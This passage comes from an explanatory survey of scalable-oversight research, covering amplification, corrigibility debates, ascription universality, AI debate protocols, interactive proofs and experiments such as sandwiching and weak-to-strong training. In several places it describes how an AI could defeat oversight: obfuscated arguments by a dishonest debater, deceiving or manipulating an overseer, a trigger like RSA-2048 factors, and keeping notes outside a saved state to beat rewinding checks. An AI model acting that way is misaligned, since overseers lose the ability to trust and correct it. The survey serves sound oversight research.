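so rare questions are complex. "When did this happen?" can come up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression, and also when someone asks whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question has *N* subquestions, then for a subquestion *Q*′,

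µ(*Q*′) > Σ µ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*,

where the sum covers every question *Qᵢ* that leads to *Q*′. The subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as none of the *Qᵢ* accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the total. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one. Even with a perfect definition, the method works only if the questions that are too simple to split further are also too simple to contain an attack. As evidence, he estimated that one person who produces a question every thirty seconds during working hours gets through about 200,000 in a year. He thought it would be easy to test whether 10⁸ random questions contained an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many questions, "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰,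 and unsure about anything in between.

Saunders worked out what those numbers allow an overseer to see. The range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly:

- 10 to 38 words of typical English text
- 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters
- 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image with sixteen shades

A low-bandwidth overseer can receive so few possible inputs that developers could in principle record the person's response to each one in a lookup table and use the table in place of the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

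To trust high-bandwidth oversight, people must believe that a sensible person with a few hours to spare will usually do the right thing and that nothing in the input will corrupt them. One corrupted copy of the overseer can corrupt the others, and this risk grows with the number of copies. Low-bandwidth oversight greatly reduces this worry, but it requires people to write instructions in advance for work they would normally leave to common sense. The instructions must cover how to divide tasks competently, keep the user in control, and approach unsettled philosophical questions.

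Saunders warns against counting reasons for confidence in high-bandwidth oversight and in low-bandwidth oversight as support for a single proposal, which leads to overconfidence. High-bandwidth oversight seems plausible because it resembles ordinary people working together, and some version of it could be built when he was writing. Christiano's optimism, as Saunders understood it, was about low-bandwidth oversight. Saunders became more nervous about amplification after noticing the difference between the two.

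### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Dai's objection about tacit knowledge begins with the example of a person who has read a great deal of English and French and can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. They can use this knowledge only when they see the whole sentence, so it is lost when the task is split among people who each see a few words.

Christiano accepted the example. In *Universality and security amplification*, he proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and tolerate the loss. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, it may know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if enough copies of the impoverished overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by working together, and if they learned to make good use of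 outside knowledge, including human translators.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extends the objection to corrigibility. A corrigible system, roughly, tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Dai argues that to be corrigible, a person forms a picture of the user, works out what a request means, and weighs it against the user's values and the need to leave the user in charge. People can't fully explain how they do this. An overseer that learned it in small pieces would be too literal and would often miss that a request was ambiguous.

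Outside experts might not fill the gap, because the system must again choose how much of a problem to show them. It may corrupt them with large pieces and then learn from corrupted people, but with small pieces it misses most of what they know. Dai saw no clear way for the system to learn corrigibility safely.

Dai also questioned what people contribute to such a system. He argued that if they can't use their natural ability to understand others, they are acting as "human transistors", and developers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano gave two reasons to keep amplification. The more important, he thought, was that it could turn an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow into a competitive one. The other was that people who see only small inputs can still express far more than hand-written code. He agreed that a small set of simple responses could not reliably detect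 ambiguity, but hoped that this ability would develop through amplification. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

### An overseer that tries to help

Christiano's reply to the objection about helpfulness depends on his definition of alignment as trying to do what people want, which he also gave on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition requires good intentions rather than correct decisions, because he believes that a system that tries to help will let people correct its mistakes.

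Dai gave the example of an AI that he asks to make some money and that hacks undetectably into his bank because it doesn't know he thinks this is wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, not corrigibility, unless the AI hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He thought a reasonably able system could avoid such a failure, and that it was not nearly severe enough to stop people from steering the system back towards what they want.

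Christiano supports this belief by arguing that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want an AI to kill them. A system with a roughly correct idea of its users would ask what they want and refrain from manipulating them. Zhu reports that Christiano also has the intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that people could easily pass on to an AI, and that a somewhat corrigible system will want to become more so. Zhu compares corrigibility to extreme caution, because someone who worries about overlooking problems will want to get better at finding them and so becomes more cautious. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if corrigibility turned out to be fragile or impossible to learn safely.

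Christiano acknowledges that good intentions are not enough to keep a group of overseers corrigible. Suppose the group asks, "What does the user want?", and passes the answer to another member with the question, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Although both questions seem harmless, the second member will pursue an approximate description of the user's values as if it were exact, and might even find reasons to stop the user from correcting it. Christiano suggests instead asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values.

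Dai and another participant didn't understand the example until Christiano explained it, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had also missed the point. Christiano replied that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. People who are trying to help would therefore need to avoid a mistake that careful readers failed to recognise in the example.

### Judging by present standards

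Steven Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) revisits the idea of approval, but without amplification. Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents, which he doesn't think would work very well, but tries to save the intuition behind them.

Byrnes begins with a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise a person's eventual rating may deceive or brainwash them to get a high one. If it instead evaluates each plan by what the person thinks now, brainwashing gets a low score, because the person would hate the idea.

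Byrnes finds a version of this in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so he is unlikely to go through with it. Byrnes takes this as proof that a generally intelligent mind can work this way.

Byrnes does not claim to have solved either of the two difficulties Demski raised. First, a human supervisor can't inspect billions of an AI's plans, so the AI must learn a stand-in for the supervisor, which may be wrong. Second, the supervisor's present knowledge limits what the AI can do. If the AI considers an experiment with "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes uses because it means nothing to the supervisor, the supervisor can't yet say whether it is worth trying.

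The same trade-off applies to choosing a new overseer. If the old overseer judges by its present standards, it is better protected against a successor with corrupted priorities, but it may reject a successor whose improvements it doesn't understand. If it defers to the successor's standards, it can accept those improvements, but it can also accept corrupted priorities. Christiano's small steps are meant to avoid this trade-off by letting the standards change only a little at a time.

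One commenter asked Byrnes what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. The commenter also suggested that the cleverest people, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, may choose mathematics because others can check their work, whereas work in philosophy or long-term strategy is much harder to check. If human approval is limited in the same way as an AI's supervisor, people are not evidence that the limitation can be overcome.

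Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower point, that imagined approval affects how people behave without providing a check on their work. A physicist may take pride in behaving as Jesus or a cartoon character would wish, although neither can assess string theory. Another commenter thought that long-term strategy was easier to verify than the discussion had made it seem, since a strategy either achieves its goals or doesn't. The commenter proposed rewarding an AI for explanations that the imagined supervisor could understand. Byrnes said that he had no plan for aligning AI and was still looking for one.

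The evidence for Christiano's five beliefs is uneven, and each would fail in a different way:

| Judgement | Evidence for it | Consequence if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple overseers approve of better ones and recognise improvements | People can often recognise an answer they couldn't have produced; Christiano expects most wrong overseers to fail harmlessly | A worse or manipulative overseer takes over and helps to choose the next |
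| More thinking improves a verdict without changing priorities | AI assistants have improved forecasts, which people can check; nobody has tested very long reflection | The overseer argues well for things its users never wanted |
| Small changes are easier to judge than large ones | Short steps are more predictable, and earlier assistants can help to check them | People approve changes whose effects are too small for them to see |
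| Hard questions reduce to questions people answer well | Examples from mathematics, and three rounds of a game about images | The overseer loses tacit knowledge, or repeats one bias in every piece |
| An overseer that tries to help is good enough even when it errs | Even a crude understanding of people rules out the worst actions; Christiano's intuition that corrigibility reinforces itself | A well-meaning overseer does serious harm before anyone can correct it |

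## Can an overseer be shown to be better informed without knowing the right answers?

Developers could rely less on their own judgement if they could prove that an overseer knows at least as much as the system it oversees. Normally that would require a set of correct answers to compare both systems with. Researchers have tried two ways to do without one. Christiano tried to define what it means for one system to be better informed than another. Theorists of AI debate treat a human judge's answers to small questions as correct, and try to prove that a judge who answers only a few of them can reach the verdict that all the answers together would support.

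### What a system believes

Christiano's definition appears in *Towards formalizing universality*. He wanted to know whether a large enough team of people, organised as in HCH or a debate, could understand everything that any simpler reasoner understands. He called this property ascription universality, an awkward name he chose to leave a better one free for a better definition.

Comparing what two systems believe requires a way to determine what each one believes. Christiano determines what the overseer, A, believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then A believes that there probably are. This method would fail with a liar, or with someone who speaks only Spanish and is asked in English, but it is good enough for an overseer whose builders want honest answers in their own language.

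The other system, C, can be any computation, including one that hides what it knows. Christiano lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- Put questions to C in some encoding, then take its answers at face value or ask which beliefs would explain them.
- Treat C as pursuing a goal. Someone who watches a program play chess, and assumes it is trying to win, might conclude that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained or lost).
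- Ask what C's output depends on. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then C knows that 113,327 is prime.
- Look at C under one condition, or at one part of it. If a bilingual system answers differently in English and Spanish, one can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it.

These methods can give different results, and Christiano doesn't choose between them. The overseer has to be better informed than C according to every reasonable method.

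### When one set of beliefs dominates another

True information almost always makes a few estimates worse, so nobody can meet the obvious definition of "better informed", which is "more accurate on every question". Suppose a fair die shows a four. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives a two a probability of 1/6. Someone who has learned that the number is even gives a two a probability of 1/3, which is further from the truth.

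Christiano therefore brings in an observer who compares the two sets of beliefs. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's, from the observer's viewpoint, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols have these meanings:

- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. It could be 1 if a transit plan keeps to its budget and 0 if it doesn't.
- 𝔼[X] is the value the observer expects X to have. When X can only be 1 or 0, this is a probability.
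- 𝔼¹[X] and 𝔼²[X] are the values that the overseer and the agent expect.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given".

The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, knowing Φ, expects the overseer's estimate to be. Christiano requires Φ to be "nice", which roughly means that it gives ranges, rather than exact values, for finitely many estimates. Without a limit like this, the definition can lead to paradoxes when X is itself about what the overseer or the agent will say.

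Suppose the overseer gives a transit plan a 0.8 probability of staying within budget, the agent that drew up the plan gives it 0.3, and the observer learns both numbers. If the overseer dominates the agent, the observer should settle on 0.8. If the observer settles on 0.6 instead, the equality fails, because its left side is 0.6 and its right side is 0.8. If the observer would have accepted 0.8 from the overseer alone, settling on 0.6 means the observer thinks the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, perhaps about the ground under a tunnel.

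An overseer can fail in this way even if its probabilities are right on average. Suppose the overseer gives each of 100 plans a 0.8 probability of staying within budget, and the observer expects 80 of them to do so. The agent rates 25 of those plans at 0.3. The observer expects 15 of the 25 to stay within budget, and 65 of the other 75. The agent's ratings separate the riskier plans from the safer ones, while the overseer rates them all the same. The agent doesn't dominate the overseer either, because an observer who hears both ratings for one of the 25 plans moves to 0.6, not to the agent's 0.3.

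No single overseer can dominate every computation, since computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C that becomes more powerful as C becomes more complex. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that one can reasonably ascribe to C. In a practical version, the overseer may also inspect C, for example by consulting its training data. Christiano mostly wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown.

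### How an overseer might catch up with an opaque program

The requirement is hard to meet because a program can work well for reasons nobody has explained. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of old photographs correctly, then uses that program on new photographs. An observer has good reason to trust the program because of its record, so an overseer that ignores the program fails the test.

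In the easiest case, the program reasons from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Christiano thinks HCH could match it in three steps:

1. Follow the program's deductions and calculate how well the axioms predict the old data.
2. Conclude by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true, because they predict the data so well.
3. Use the axioms to work out whatever the program would conclude about a new case.

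If the program instead simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, one could attribute many beliefs about them to the program. The overseer would then need a "bridging" hypothesis that connects atoms to people. Christiano hoped that searching for such a hypothesis would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He worried more about programs that "just work" by some alien method, with no comprehensible argument behind them. He called his account of how an overseer might learn to interpret such a program "pretty speculative".

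### Judging an agent that knows more

Developers who train an agent on an overseer's ratings need the overseer to know whatever the agent knows about its own actions. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that takes an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer who cares about the action's utility, U(y). B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent if, roughly, the agent can't tell where the estimate is wrong. In that case, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the utility from the agent's perspective.

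Being better informed than the agent is difficult even for a smarter overseer. An agent asked to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better writer, but it can't search every book, whereas the agent knows where the story came from.

A universal overseer would know about the book because the agent does. More generally, suppose the overseer rewards each action with the utility it expects that action to produce, and the agent chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns more. Let X be U(a₁) − U(a₂), and let Φ include the fact that the overseer expects more from a₁. The right side of the dominance condition is then positive, so the left side must be positive too. The observer therefore also expects a₁ to be better, and no further information about the agent's beliefs would reverse this.

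The argument assumes that the agent chooses the action with the higher reward, which may stop being true after training. For example, an agent might have learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A universal overseer knows what the agent knows now, but the agent may not know what it will do in a situation it has never met. Christiano treats this as a separate problem and suggests searching for situations in which the agent would misbehave.

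### Which ascriptions are reasonable?

Christiano says the word "reasonable" is the biggest source of informality in his definition. His guide is that the way we ascribe knowledge to a program must not itself supply that knowledge. For example, a program that outputs 1 for every number also outputs 1 for 113,327, but anyone who took this to mean that the program knows 113,327 is prime would be supplying that knowledge from outside.

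One commenter objected that people can't deduce a system's beliefs or preferences from its outputs unless they first decide in what ways the system is irrational. Answering a similar question, Christiano said he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes. The overseer has to compete with every reasonable ascription of beliefs at once. Even if someone ascribed beliefs about what pleases God to an addition program, the program would be no harder to dominate, because nothing it does makes those beliefs accurate.

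The reply deals with arbitrary ascriptions, but not with ascriptions made by working out the right answer and then attributing it to the program. No overseer could reliably compete with those. Someone still has to decide how to distinguish interpreting a program from solving its problem.

### Whose viewpoint?

Whether an overseer dominates an agent can depend on the observer, because the overseer has to know everything the observer knows. Christiano could regard a debate as universal if he judged it himself, but if Alice judged it, he would also have to believe that she knew everything he did. In practice, he expected conclusions such as "Google engineers believe that the AI they've built serves the user's interests reasonably well", which the user might disagree with.

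A commenter pointed out that if X is a random number that the observer has just thought of, the overseer can't know it and the equality fails. The commenter proposed a weaker condition, in which an observer who already knows the overseer's estimate of X learns nothing more about X from Φ:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

A reply gave an abstract counterexample, which is easier to follow with a concrete case. A city has secretly chosen the eastern of two sites for a bus depot, and the observer knows this. The overseer and the agent don't know which site the city chose, but they know that the depot would cost 20 million at the western site and 80 million at the eastern one. The overseer considers the two sites equally likely, so it expects a cost of 50 million. When the observer learns what the overseer believes about the eastern site, the observer's own estimate rises to 80 million.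 The weaker condition therefore fails too, even though the agent knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

Low-bandwidth overseers lose some of what an ordinary person knows, so they can't be universal from an ordinary person's viewpoint. Christiano suggested assessing them from an equally limited viewpoint, but he recognised that this risks assuming what needs to be shown, since somebody has to judge whether that viewpoint is good enough.

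When a commenter asked why anyone should trust such a viewpoint, Christiano imagined convincing somebody that a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to produce good outcomes. He thought this should be reassuring overall, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have predicted. He agreed that having to reason this way looked like a fault in the definition. He expected that a better definition would not need the observer, probably because it would define justified belief directly, but he thought philosophers had not made enough progress on that problem for his purposes.

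### Believing that an overseer dominates

The observer may also be wrong. In the extreme case, an observer who accepted everything the overseer said would consider the overseer dominant however bad it was. If an agent plans to trick the overseer, dominance means that the observer doesn't expect the trick to work, but it still could.

Christiano thought this was good enough. People worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, and a technique that removes those reasons has dealt with the original problem. The condition is also stricter than ordinary trust, because the observer has to keep trusting the overseer after learning any "nice" fact about both sets of beliefs. If the agent designs a computer with a backdoor and knows that an attack through it would work, a dominant overseer knows that too.

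An agent can still get lucky by acting on an assumption that the overseer has good reason to reject. Someone who searched through enough agents might find one that keeps getting lucky. To address this, Christiano required the overseer to dominate both the search and the agent it produces.

Developers can't run any of this as a test, because Christiano's ways of ascribing beliefs are hypothetical procedures that he never meant anyone to apply to a real program. His definition specifies what developers would have to believe about an overseer, but they would still need an argument for believing it, and he offered only sketches of one.

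### Debate under optimal play

As in Christiano's game about images, a human who judges a debate between two AI systems needs to understand only the point on which they finally disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent picks out a step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the program uses, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

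If debaters divide an argument into ten parts, then divide each part into ten, and so on for six rounds, the argument has a million pieces, of which the judge examines only one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that with optimal play, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result also holds if some steps consult an "oracle", a black box that answers questions, which in AI oversight stands for human judgement.

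The theorem therefore takes the judge's answers to the small questions as given. Any bias in them carries over into the "correct" verdict, and the theorem still holds.

The assumptions about the debaters are strong too. The original theorem gives both debaters unlimited computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that debate needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. The 2018 paper justified this with the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but acknowledged that it might not be.

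### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how lying can be easier. Suppose the question is whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it is composite, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range must contain a factor but doesn't know which to challenge. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest debater can divide that range into ten smaller ones and repeat the claim for each.

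This is an obfuscated argument. After six such rounds, there are a million ranges, and the honest debater has almost no chance of having picked one that contains a factor. The honest debater knows the argument is wrong but can't point to the mistake, and so looks to the judge just like a bad opponent of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

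Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published one solution in 2024, which is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computation. However, the debaters can no longer skip most of the argument, and somebody has to document every part of the program in the earlier example.

### Debating probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the skipping but change what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns more the further off he was, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Bob's old probability is checked against his new ones until the last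 round, when it is checked against the human judge's answer.

Alice can't gain much from a flaw that she can't find herself. Suppose she produces ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by at most 0.01.

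The researchers prove two things:

- An honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays. Here *d* is the depth to which the protocol splits the claim, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.
- For any Alice, there is a Bob with somewhat more computation who limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

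Alice can therefore get the full payoff only if she is right almost all the time. As long as Bob plays well, developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had worked, even without knowing the right answers.

The value of ρ depends on the kind of argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, serious flaws in a quarter of those favorable studies could remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be right, ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. With *d* = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

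For ten subclaims, ρ can be at most 10, but at that value the guarantee requires more computation than writing out the whole argument. A correct argument that needs every step to hold may therefore fail to convince. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. Their bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten, so the guarantee is practical only for very few subclaims at a time.

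The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined sensitivity using conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors. The theorem still treats the human judge as an oracle whose answers are the truth.

### Proofs without an honest opponent

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater. A single AI, which may be lying, has to convince the judge through an interactive proof, in which the judge asks questions that are likely to expose a lie. Such a proof can't be efficient for every task that relies on human judgement. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the judge has to check them all.

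The researchers therefore consider tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers changes. Suppose changing 5% of the answers never changes the result. An AI that claims a wrong result then has to misreport more than 5% of the answers, and a judge who checks 59 at random has a better than 95% chance of catching at least one misreported answer. The rest of the proof ensures that the AI can't adjust its other claims after it learns which ones the judge will check.

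Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work the checks require by relying on developers' ability to save and restore an AI's state. The judge asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This fails if the AI can keep notes outside the saved state. In an experiment where an image classifier stood in for the human, the judge needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers, compared with up to 67 million to do the whole computation directly.

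Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume that a few changed answers won't change the conclusion, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. Where the assumption fails, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional mistakes, but not against a bias that most people share.

### Judges who make mistakes

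In these proofs, human answers define what is correct, and the verifier that selects and compares them is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that algorithm with a fallible person. It assumes that each claim is either true or false, regardless of what the person thinks.

Their main example is an organiser who checks an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet *J* requirements, and the organiser repeatedly picks one at random and compares it with the records. If there is a conflict, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of landing on it. A false claim therefore passes a correctly executed check with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit rises to

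q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI says. They also prove that, if the evidence can reach the threshold in the available time, the organiser accepts a true claim with at least the probability that in every round the AI answers adequately and the organiser checks correctly.

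Adding passes strengthens the first guarantee but weakens the second. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passes. The chance of executing all 332 checks without error can be as low as 0.9³³², or less than one in a trillion, so the second guarantee is worthless. Even at *c* = 0.999, the organiser needs 299 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only about 74%.

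Fewer, stronger checks work better. In another example, a person verifies the product of two matrices. If they multiply the matrices again in one go, the chance of accepting a wrong product can be as high as 6.2%, because they may make a mistake. Five short randomised checks lower that limit to 3.3% and still guarantee at least a 91% chance of accepting a correct product. But these figures rest on assumed error rates, and nobody has tested whether people achieve them. An average success rate would not be enough, since *c* has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against an AI that presents accurate answers in a confusing way.

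Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the acceptance threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged and 67% of the right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was evidence of a right answer only on GPQA Diamond.

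The guarantees cover only claims that are either true or false and have evidence a person can examine. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, which would include whether a transit plan is fair.

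## What have experiments with hidden answer keys found?

Researchers have no records that settle whether a transit plan is fair, so they can't score an overseer's verdict on it. To test whether help improves an overseer, they usually choose questions they can already answer. They hide the answer key from the judge, let the judge decide with and without help, and score both sets of verdicts. The judge is then roughly in the position of an overseer with no explicit objective, but the researchers can still count its mistakes.

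### A program in place of the human

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification by training a model on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, or working out where an item ends up after as many as 64 rounds of the same shuffle. They could compute every answer, but they didn't train the model on those answers. Instead, a hand-written program took the place of a human judge, splitting each question into easier ones and combining the model's replies. For example, to find where 64 shuffles take an item, one can ask where 32 shuffles take it, then where another 32 take it from there.

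For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on correct answers. Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". They took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but they had to be given only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

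The loop could have failed because the model was learning from answers it had partly produced itself, and those answers were random at the start. The model still improved, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure how much.

The experiments leave out the human judgement that amplification is supposed to rely on. In the real proposal, a person decides how to divide a question and how to combine the partial answers, and may get either wrong. In the experiments, the program's method was sound, so accurate partial answers always led to an accurate whole. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways they would do it.

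### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design she called sandwiching. It needs a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, including their writing. Once the participants are satisfied, the experts assess the result.

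In one of Cotra's examples, participants with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model was trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and uninformed opinion. Clinicians would then judge whether the participants had succeeded. If they had failed, the researchers would revise the technique and try again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because once a system outperforms every expert, no expert will be able to judge whether its overseer has succeeded.

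Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and a list of correct answers replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a collection that covers many school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The second group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

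People who used the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. These were large gains from conversation alone, but the experiment was small. Each group had five members and answered 100 questions, and the researchers left one member of each group out of the results. The omitted participants had beaten the model's best result without help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the others. Excluding them makes sense in a study of people who know less than the model, but it leaves only four people per task. The model also made frequent mistakes, though no one had instructed it to mislead its users.

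### Two debaters or one consultant

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges against advisers who did have such an instruction. The researchers used human advisers because they wanted them to argue as well as a future AI might. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The advisers could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which on average revealed at most 1.8% of the story per round.

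In a debate, two advisers defended different answers. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is meant to resemble the worst case of training an AI on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the AI learns only to sound truthful.

The judge could end the session after any round, and received the score

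log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who immediately gave the correct answer 80% would score −0.32. A judge who took three more rounds to reach 90% would score −0.30, which is barely better. The penalty discouraged judges from continuing until the advisers had quoted the whole story.

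Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about two thirds as long. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful advisers should make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. But they found no difference between the two protocols when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the opponent to matter.

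Later researchers used language models as judges too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the same reading dataset, with both human and model judges, and found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, and stronger debaters generally made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work.

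Consultancy is easy to beat, though, because half the time its judge hears only the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge that answered the question itself. Debate helped on reading tasks, where the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate helped little or not at all. Even on the reading tasks, the judge did better with the article itself than with a debate about it.

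These comparisons assign answers to the advisers, but an AI in training would choose its own, so Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the advisers chose. A judge who heard a single consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training on that judge's verdicts would therefore reinforce wrong answers as well as right ones. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge accepted far fewer wrong choices, but also slightly fewer right ones. This is better evidence for debate than the headline comparison, because it shows whether training would reinforce an AI's own mistakes.

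*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested the two protocols on factual claims that divide people. Debate was again more accurate with every kind of judge tested. The best judges were language models that had adopted the personas of particular people and whose debaters knew those personas. They were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges. Though controversial, the claims had correct answers that the researchers could use to score the verdicts.

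### Strong students of weak supervisors

Debate tries to make a weak judge more accurate. One can instead leave the judge as it is and ask whether a strong model can learn more from it than it knows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced an experiment for this, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
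2. Let the supervisor label other questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on its labels. This is the student.
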